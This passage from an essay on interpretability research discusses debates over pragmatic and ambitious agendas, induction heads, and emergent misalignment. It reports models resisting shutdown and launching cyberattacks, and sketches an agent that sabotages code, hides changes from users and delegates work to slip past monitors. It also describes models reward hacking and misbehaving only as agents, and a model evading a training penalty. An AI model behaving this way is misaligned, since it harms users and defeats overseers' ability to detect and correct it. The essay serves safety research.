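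Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. It used to focus on fully understanding models, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team changed its focus partly because the company increasingly has to explain incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

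Anthropic's change of approach suggests that a second experienced team finds the pragmatic case persuasive, although a company with incidents to explain would have reason to change course whether or not it accepted the premises. Google DeepMind advises trying the simplest methods first, and reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was enough to suggest why it resisted shutdown. But reading a model's reasoning is less informative when the model leaves some of it unwritten, so methods that examine the model's internals can more easily improve on it.

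### How far off complete understanding is

Google DeepMind gives several reasons for pessimism about reaching complete understanding. Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) keep finding concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Models now hold long conversations and use tools, so researchers may have to explain a long series of computations to account for one behaviour. Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier.

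In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) replies that the field has made more progress than this suggests. Gao, who helped develop the weight-sparse transformers, compares their circuits with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. The older circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while the newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

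The newer circuits also passed a slightly harder test. Both teams replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, but Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole pretraining distribution, while Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences much like the test sentences. Averages over such similar sentences can preserve information they all share, which may help the circuit.

Gao concedes that the comparison is between models built to be readable and one that was not, and that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next goal would be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Patterns that recur in it might suggest ways to interpret something like GPT-2 with fewer resources, and then larger models. Under this plan, sparse training could be valuable even if it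 never works for the largest models, provided the patterns also occur in normally trained models.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, challenges the pessimists more radically. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah worked on the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which an image classifier seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons.

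In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata also found that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function, and about 7% had two related functions. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Functions that look unrelated often developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is typical, researchers can study neurons directly and worry less about the unstable features of SAEs. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

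Other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher can describe what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. If the result holds up, it removes one of the main obstacles to complete understanding, but self-repair and long interactions would remain.

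### Whether it is possible at all

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt the whole mechanistic project. They regard language models as complex systems whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following each molecule.

The main argument Hendrycks and Hiscott make is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of what a model does. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long, less than a billionth of that size. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a summary to omit the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

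This is a good argument against a single short explanation of a whole model. Particular behaviours, such as closing a quotation mark, could still have short explanations. The whole model could also have a very long explanation that people consult in parts, as engineers do with software too large for anyone to remember.

A commenter on Gao's essay anticipated that reply. The commenter argued that a researcher could be certain of the answer to even one question about a model only by showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network could change it, which would again require examining the whole network in detail. If Gao would accept well-supported but uncertain answers, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious. Gao admits that complete understanding may be impossible and has no watertight definition of it, but thinks the possible benefits justify the attempt.

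Potts had earlier answered the general argument from complexity in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists, Potts added, have not given up on understanding living things. But they have succeeded without a complete account of any animal, so the comparison supports the hope of partial understanding more than complete understanding.

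Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this in May 2025, before Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the published research on Gemini's probes. Their assessment now looks too harsh for work on model internals as a whole.

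But those successes came from using directions spread across many neurons, without tracing circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a similar approach. They favour representation engineering, which finds and alters such patterns directly, and they would reduce spending on circuit research without ending it. Their practical advice is therefore closer to Google DeepMind's than their title suggests.

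Their point about unusual cases is also a problem for the pragmatic programme. Google DeepMind believes that some legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, alongside a long tail of messy heuristics. Its successes have come from the legible structure, and it is willing to ignore the heuristics or only limit their effects. If a dangerous behaviour depends on those heuristics, methods that work well on ordinary behaviour could miss it.

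### Whether partial understanding is enough

People in this debate disagree about whether partial understanding will be enough for more capable models, though few deny that it has had some uses. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people muddle through, when combined with other methods. Taken literally, that means missing about a fifth of the concepts in use, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. This may be acceptable if the misses are random, but it is much less reassuring if a model is hiding something.

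Gao thinks deeper understanding can help people choose between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when they want to know whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to inspect the program's whole state, which often exposes several false assumptions at once.

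The other advantage is that understanding may carry over to new models. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Developers who know why it works can better predict which changes would break it.

Google DeepMind replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. It also doubts that people can predict which basic research will transfer, and observes that much mechanistic work does not. It suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant across several model designs, such as superposition. Since Cammarata's essay, even superposition looks like a less safe choice, which supports the team's point that choosing is hard.

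Biderman and colleagues object that repairs to a finished model leave the causes of its behaviour in place. They are arguing against "safety pragmatism", the view that developers should reduce harm now through post-training because they cannot wait for a deeper theory. They cite research showing that such repairs are fragile. People have weakened models' safety training by fine-tuning them on harmless data, and have bypassed it by putting requests in the past tense or in languages with little training data. They also cite Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google turned off the recognition of primates, and more than a decade after the error the software still could not identify a gorilla.

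Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are often necessary, but they want a science of training to supplement these and eventually provide more reliable ones. Their criticism applies to only some of what Google DeepMind proposes. A probe that flags requests for help with cyberattacks does not address the causes of those requests, but it is meant only to detect them. The team also supervised a project that intervened during training. Researchers fine-tuned a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from its activations during training so that the model would not learn to rely on the cue. The criticism is more serious for a developer who suppresses a bad behaviour after training and then treats the problem as solved.

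### Two monitors

To see what understanding adds, suppose a company has two monitors for catching an AI agent that sabotages its programming work. In tests, each catches 95% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of the honest work. Nobody knows what monitor A responds to. Monitor B reads a feature that is active when the agent represents a change as something to hide from the user, and researchers have confirmed this by altering the feature. The agent then starts delegating work to other agents, which it never did in the tests.

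The company can't choose between the monitors by their scores, because two monitors can agree on familiar inputs and differ on new ones. But with monitor B, the researchers can check whether the same feature is active when the agent deceives another agent instead of the user. If it is not, they can predict which cases the monitor will miss. With monitor A, they have to gather new examples or wait for it to fail.

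Monitor A might still be more accurate. Understanding monitor B gives the company a way to judge when to trust it, but does not improve its performance. This advantage is small if the company can easily create examples of the new kind of sabotage and test both monitors on them, but much larger when nobody can produce good examples, as with behaviour that may appear only in future models.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks for which several rules gave perfect accuracy on familiar inputs but different answers on unfamiliar ones. They successfully predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs by looking only at its attention patterns on familiar ones. Test scores on the familiar inputs would not have been enough to make these predictions, because they did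 not distinguish the models.

When Li and colleagues removed attention patterns that predicted a rule, they found that some had been suppressing it. These patterns reliably predicted the rule without causing it, so a forecast can succeed even when the obvious causal explanation is wrong. This supports the pragmatic view that partial understanding can be useful. But Li and colleagues could check the relationship in hundreds of models, while a company with one agent would have to rely much more on knowing why a predictor works.

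A monitor also needs to be more than readable. For example, probes built from labelled SAE features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar text. Monitor B's advantage depends on whether the researchers correctly identified what the feature does.

### Feedback and curiosity

The team's main evidence that researchers deceive themselves is that it spent a year improving SAEs without learning what they were good for. Gao agrees that a field needs objective feedback but thinks ambitious work can provide its own. In one test, researchers use a written explanation of when a feature is active to predict its activations, replace the real values with the predictions, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Another test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not matter. If performance drops, the explanation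 has left something out.

Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, and wants the field to reward rigour even when a more rigorous result looks no more impressive than an older one. But a test that every method fails cannot show which is best, so researchers have to use weaker tests, some of which have been misleading. For instance, automatic interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks.

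The Google DeepMind team would judge ambitious interpretability work by its results on tasks, not by how accurately it approximates activations. The team counts a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as such a result, so Gao could meet this standard without building anything useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives a reason to doubt that this generous standard would last in practice. Internal methods usually require more resources than prompting, and pragmatic researchers have to compare the two. Projects then continue only if they beat the prompting baseline, whether or not they explained anything. Google DeepMind's separate standard for research that offers understanding would protect projects that explain something without beating a baseline, if funders and reviewers apply it.

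Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the pragmatic programme with the history of the telescope. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which let people with poor eyesight go on working. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in Venice the next year, built one within days, and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships hours before the naked eye could see them, and the Senate doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. This was evidence for Copernicus's view that the Earth is not the centre of everything.

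Galileo's story suggests that people cannot always choose the most important use of a tool in advance. A proxy task about spotting ships would not have led anyone to study Jupiter. But Galileo depended on lenses that craftsmen had developed for practical reasons, and he got clear results quickly enough that a time limit might not have stopped him. When a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing a major scientific question, Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the text. So the example supports curiosity about important questions that a new tool can help answer, and Google DeepMind's exploratory projects also allow that kind of curiosity.

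Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They want some of the field to pursue it, but think researchers already do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They describe their two-week limit as a point at which to decide whether to continue.

A commenter named Richard objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both claims can be true, since rare breakthroughs may matter a great deal even if most progress is gradual.

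The team would want frequent feedback even if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress consists of shorter steps. It also takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years, and especially values work that would be useful by then.

Automation could weaken this argument from time by making ambitious research much faster. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. An assistant might learn to summarise a model's activations as a short list of concepts that people can inspect, and to predict the model's behaviour from that list alone. The assistant could come to understand the model far more fully than any person does. Biderman and colleagues warn more generally that if the research process becomes a black box, people gain neither predictive theories nor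 principled control. Whether such an assistant would count as progress towards complete understanding depends on whether people must have that understanding themselves.

### Facts and goals

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Other researchers can repeat Cammarata's audits on more models and check whether descriptions of neurons predict the effects of altering those neurons. They can test Gao's claim about new models by applying two fixes to later models, one that people understand and one that they don't, and recording which fails first and whether anyone predicted the failure. It is harder to measure how much one more researcher would contribute to each programme, so people will probably keep disagreeing about this even if they agree on the experimental results.

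Other disagreements come from different goals. Bau divides interpretability into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and investigating what thinking is. He considers the second the most important and defends the third even if it has no practical use. No result on a safety task could show that he is wrong to value it. Google DeepMind accepts that someone with a purely scientific goal doesn't need a theory of how the work will help as much.

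People also differ in how much assurance they want. Partial understanding may be enough to show that a model has a hidden objective, because researchers need only one convincing piece of evidence. Showing that it has none would take something close to complete understanding, because they would have to rule out every place in the network where one might be. Researchers who only want to catch more problems than they did last year do not need to understand the model that thoroughly.

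## Induction heads and emergent misalignment under all three questions

Researchers have asked all three questions about induction heads and emergent misalignment. They worked out how induction heads complete repeated patterns before they knew much about how the heads form or how that knowledge could be used. In emergent misalignment, training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers observed this behaviour before anyone could explain it.

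### Two heads on a four-token string

Suppose the text so far is "fig drum oak fig", with one token per word, and the model has to predict the next token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the identity of that earlier token into the residual stream. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Token | Token before it |
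|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | none |
| 2 | drum | fig |
| 3 | oak | drum |
| 4 | fig | oak |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4 it computes its query from the current token, "fig", but it computes its keys from the information in the last column. Only position 2 has "fig" there. If the query and key score 6 at that position and 0 at the other three, position 2 gets a share of attention equal to

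$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 3} \approx 0.99.$$

The head takes its value from the token at position 2 itself, so it copies "drum" and raises that token's probability. If the software then appends "drum", the same two heads match it to position 3 and raise the probability of "oak". So they can continue a repeated passage even if it never appeared in training.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out from finished models, without checkpoints. Later experiments support their account. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both previous-token heads from a 127-million-parameter model cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The researchers also set up a synthetic version of the circuit, and its heads scored 0.74–0.81 before any training. Building a working copy from a description is a harder test of that description than predicting the effect of an ablation.

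Exact matching is a simplification, though. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can also give some weight to earlier contexts that match only partly. Older n-gram models used a similar technique, called smoothing, to handle word sequences that were rare or absent in their training data.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues needed to know the mechanism before they could tell when it appeared in training. They tested each head on repeated random tokens and scored it by how much it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They tracked these scores through the training of many transformers.

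They compared the scores with in-context learning. This term often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it answers "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly, to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. They measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th.

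The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. People who knew nothing about attention heads could have noticed the bump, but they could not have learned from it what had formed.

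The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues accepted that the timing could have another explanation. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each key $k_j$ became a mixture with the key before it:

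$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where each head learns its own $s$ between 0 and 1. The keys now contain information about the previous token, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally never show the jump in in-context learning, now did. In models with two or more layers it came earlier.

They also removed induction heads from small models after training. In those without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no ablations and only 15 checkpoints for their largest models, so, as they acknowledged, their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models was correlational.

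### Why the heads form suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a jump in accuracy in a transformer with two layers of attention heads. Each input contained two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then another picture of one of those characters, which the model had to label. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the model could not memorise them. At first it guessed between the two labels in the input and was right half the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

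To find out what delayed the formation of the heads, the researchers "clamped" parts of the circuit, fixing some activations at the right values from the start of training and letting the model learn the rest. They identified three parts that the model has to learn: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the answer to the output. When they supplied everything except the copying, the model learned that part smoothly, with no sudden jump. When they supplied everything except the matching, learning was also much smoother than in ordinary training.

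So no part has to be complete before the others can start. Each is of little use until the others exist, and that is enough to produce a plateau followed by a jump. A simplified version of the researchers' own toy model shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, with a loss of

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

The pressure on $a$ to grow is $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three strengths are 0.1, this is about 0.01. If $a$ is still 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as great. All three parts therefore improve very slowly at first and then quickly together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that only three of a toy model's 19 effective parameters drove the jump, and that training those three alone produced the jump slightly sooner.

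The division into parts also explains some differences in timing. Adding characters to the task made the matching harder to learn, while adding labels made the copying harder. Both delayed the jump, so someone who saw only the loss curve could not tell which was the cause.

As in GPT-2 Small, redundant heads made ablation misleading. Removing the strongest of the model's several induction heads lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other head had even less effect. The strongest head alone could do the task with 98% accuracy, and so could the others together. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also describes compensation in a language model, Pythia-160M, where some heads became stronger as others weakened. This did not happen in the much smaller Pythia-14M.

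### When in-context learning fades

Whereas Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning appear and stay, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that it can also disappear. They used pictures and labels again, but each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either find the answer in the input or memorise it. To see which it did, they tested it on inputs with new labels, where it could answer correctly only by reading the input.

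Accuracy on this test rose, then fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same set-up did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million. Making the models deeper did not help. Making some characters much more common than others delayed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

In a smaller version of the experiment, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the induction heads in the second layer had hardly changed. The first-layer heads, however, had stopped attending to the previous token and now attended to their own position. As a result, the second-layer heads picked out whichever label the model had memorised for the final picture. If training had always paired the character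 in that picture with label 24, the model now chose 24 wherever that label appeared in the input, even next to a different character.

To check this, the researchers put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. At checkpoints after the initial jump, the swap barely changed the model's behaviour, so changes in the second layer could not explain the decline. Here a developmental answer corrected a mechanistic one. Whether a second-layer head is doing induction depends on the first layer's output, so a label that was right at one checkpoint can be wrong at a later one.

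These results come from artificial data with a limited set of pictures to memorise. New names and phrases keep appearing in ordinary text, so copying from context remains more useful for a language model. In Pythia models, induction scores level off or decline slightly after their initial rise.

### How far trained language models rely on induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts with correctly answered examples of a task, insert the average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

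The two groups of heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to their function-vector scores, few-shot accuracy fell. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, at least in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely when they kept the induction heads.

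In models above 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning now looks too broad if it covers few-shot learning in larger models. It is more plausible if it covers only how predictions improve over the length of a text.

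The balance also depends on how people build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that gain layers during training, or that apply the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than standard models do.

Yin and Steinhardt then looked at training checkpoints for seven Pythia models. Like Tigges and colleagues, they saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000. Function-vector heads followed at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, and proposed testing this by interfering with induction heads during training.

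Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a test of this kind. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on any token it could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed most of the reward for copying. At step 5,000, the model continued random repeated sequences correctly only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model, trained with the loss ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens did not cause the drop.

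The researchers then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital. In some of these tasks the right answer happens to appear among the examples, so they also ran a version in which it never did:

| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, usual prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
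| Few-shot accuracy, answer not in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model trained without the reward for copying never had the sudden jump, yet it learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model and still developed function-vector heads. The phase change is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea is still possible, because the model kept a few weak induction heads, which might have been enough. Accuracy was low in both models, and the main results come from one random seed, though runs with two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

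Yin and Steinhardt did not need checkpoints to find out which heads a finished model uses. But they could not have learned from finished models whether one kind of head has to form before the other. Checkpoints from ordinary training suggested an answer, but a new training run then weakened the case for it.

### From induction heads to H3 and Mamba

The best-known practical use of this research is in the design of alternatives to the transformer. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead keeps a running summary $x_i$ of fixed size, which it updates with each new input $u_i$:

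$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i.$$

State space models need less compute than transformers for long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks to investigate why. In the induction-head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to give the value that goes with a key. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that abilities like these account for most in-context learning.

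| Two-layer model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They designed the H3 layer to supply the missing abilities. One part of the layer keeps the last few tokens, another can store information for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals together lets the layer compare tokens. To remember that 3 followed "a", the layer stores 3 long-term only if the token before it was "a", then outputs 3 when "a" comes up again. This is close to what the pair of attention heads does with "fig" and "drum".

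H3 also did better than the older state space models on real text. In models of about 125 million parameters, it had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models. A transformer reached 20.6, and a hybrid of H3 that kept two attention layers reached 19.6.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists H3 among the improvements that the discovery of induction heads led to. Fu and colleagues say that the tasks motivated their design, which is good documentary evidence of some influence. It is much harder to say whether they would have built H3 without that discovery. Associative recall came from earlier work, and the multiplication came from the existing method of linear attention. They also needed only a description of what induction heads accomplish, so they could have written the same test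 without knowing which attention heads are responsible or when those heads form in training.

The case is weaker for Mamba, a later and better-known architecture. Gu and Dao (2023) write that they drew on intuition from artificial tasks, including one named after induction heads. These tasks showed that a model with fixed update rules cannot retain information selectively based on its content, so they made the rules depend on the input. But they also call this kind of selection "quite natural" and mention earlier attempts at special cases of it. Mamba's design also builds partly on H3, so some of the influence may be indirect.

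Even so, this kind of influence seems unusual. Orgad and colleagues cite a citation study that found that interpretability papers mostly influence how other researchers think, and that few citing papers credit them with a change to training or architecture.

Fu and colleagues built H3 partly on the claim that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Later research has narrowed that claim, but the design did not need all of it to be true. In the text that Şahin and colleagues used, an earlier matching pair of tokens could predict 31.7% of the tokens, so a model that copies badly will do worse on much of that text, regardless of which heads drive few-shot learning. H3's success therefore supports the idea that copying matters for predicting text, but it is weak evidence for the full claim about induction heads.

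More recent designs use the idea more directly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a dedicated copying component. They copied better than standard models and formed only 4 induction heads in a test where the standard models had 13 to 15. In *What Survives the Reset*, an earlier round of training on English gave models a head start, most of which came from one induction circuit. After 10 million words of further training, their perplexity was 45% lower than that of models that started from random weights, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower. A ready-made circuit seems to help mainly when there is little training text.

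### What changes in a misaligned model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then also gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the code alone can't explain it.

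Other researchers soon found that models misaligned by different training runs shared nearly the same direction in activation space. They could also turn the bad behaviour up or down through single features that resembled a persona, meaning a character the model can play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises this work.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and "jailbreak" characters became stronger, while features related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Steering with individual features made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and restored misaligned models almost to normal. The recovery is better evidence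 about the mechanism, because if removing a feature restores good behaviour, the misaligned model was probably relying on it.

On this account, pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, including villains. A malicious character might write insecure code without a warning, so training can fit the examples by strengthening that character, which then affects the model's answers on every subject. This would also explain the result with the security class, since helping a student does not suggest malice.

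*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To test whether this damage is necessary for emergent misalignment, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve each character's original questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the damage would not be necessary.

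### When the change happens

Researchers found the persona features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so they did not need to know when the change happened. But the features raised a developmental question that the behaviour alone had not. If fine-tuning only strengthens a character the model can already represent, much of the explanation lies in pretraining.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from a public pretraining corpus for the source of the features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This fits the persona account, but a document can match a feature closely without having caused the model to learn it. To establish the cause, researchers would have to pretrain models with and without such stories, as they have done with repeated text to study induction heads.

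The timing within fine-tuning is less well understood. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced small misaligned models for other researchers to study, and reported a sudden internal change during fine-tuning that corresponded to a sudden change in behaviour. Researchers can find when the behaviour changes by testing each checkpoint, without a theory of the model's internals. They need a feature or direction to measure before they can find when the internal change occurs, just as Olsson and colleagues needed a score for induction heads.

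*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* recommends tracking internal and behavioural measures together throughout fine-tuning and comparing them with harmless training runs. Tracking both shows whether the internal measure changes before the behaviour does, which it must do to give early warning. The comparison matters because fine-tuning a model to write crime fiction might also strengthen a villain feature, and a developer would not want to stop that run.

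### Detection and correction

The baseline for detection is to ask the model questions and read its answers. If a model misbehaves in a proportion $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in $n$ independent questions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, 100 questions give a 63% chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once, and 500 give more than 99%. Behavioural tests are therefore hard to beat when the bad behaviour shows up, even rarely, in the situations that developers test. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related case from 2025, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. The problem showed in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part.

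The formula also shows that such tests fail when $p$ is zero on the kind of question developers ask, however many of those questions they ask. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which this happened. Their models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. Standard alignment training made the models behave well on chat-like prompts, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed that they still misbehaved when they worked as agents.

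An internal measure would be useful here if a persona feature stayed unusually active during harmless chats. But developers could also add agent tasks to their tests, so an internal measure should be compared with a broad set of behavioural tests. The internal measure is more likely to outperform them when nobody knows which situations to test.

Correction also has a simple baseline, which is further fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied persona features in 2025, found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. A developer can do this without knowing about any feature. Steering can also bring a model back almost to normal, but that alone does not make it better than fine-tuning. The result from MacDiarmid and colleagues is a reason to check any correction on agent tasks as well as chat.

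Preventing the problem during fine-tuning would be better still. MacDiarmid and colleagues broke the association between exploiting the scoring and being bad in general, and according to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, this eliminated the broader misalignment. The idea follows from the persona account, but applying it doesn't require measuring activations.

Other researchers have tried intervening directly on the persona directions. A soft penalty adds to the training loss when a model uses an unwanted direction. In one study, the model had learned to bypass the penalty by the second pass through the data. Runjin Chen and colleagues found that a similar penalty failed because the model came to represent the same trait along other directions during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports more success with a hard projection, which removes the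 chosen directions completely. The misalignment did not return in a second pass.

These attempts at prevention forced researchers to revise the mechanistic answer. Steering had shown that a single direction could control the behaviour in a finished model, but the failed penalties showed that training can produce the trait without that direction if using it is penalised. A developer who monitored only the original direction during such a run could see no increase along it while the model became misaligned.

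## How the three aims depend on one another in NLP research

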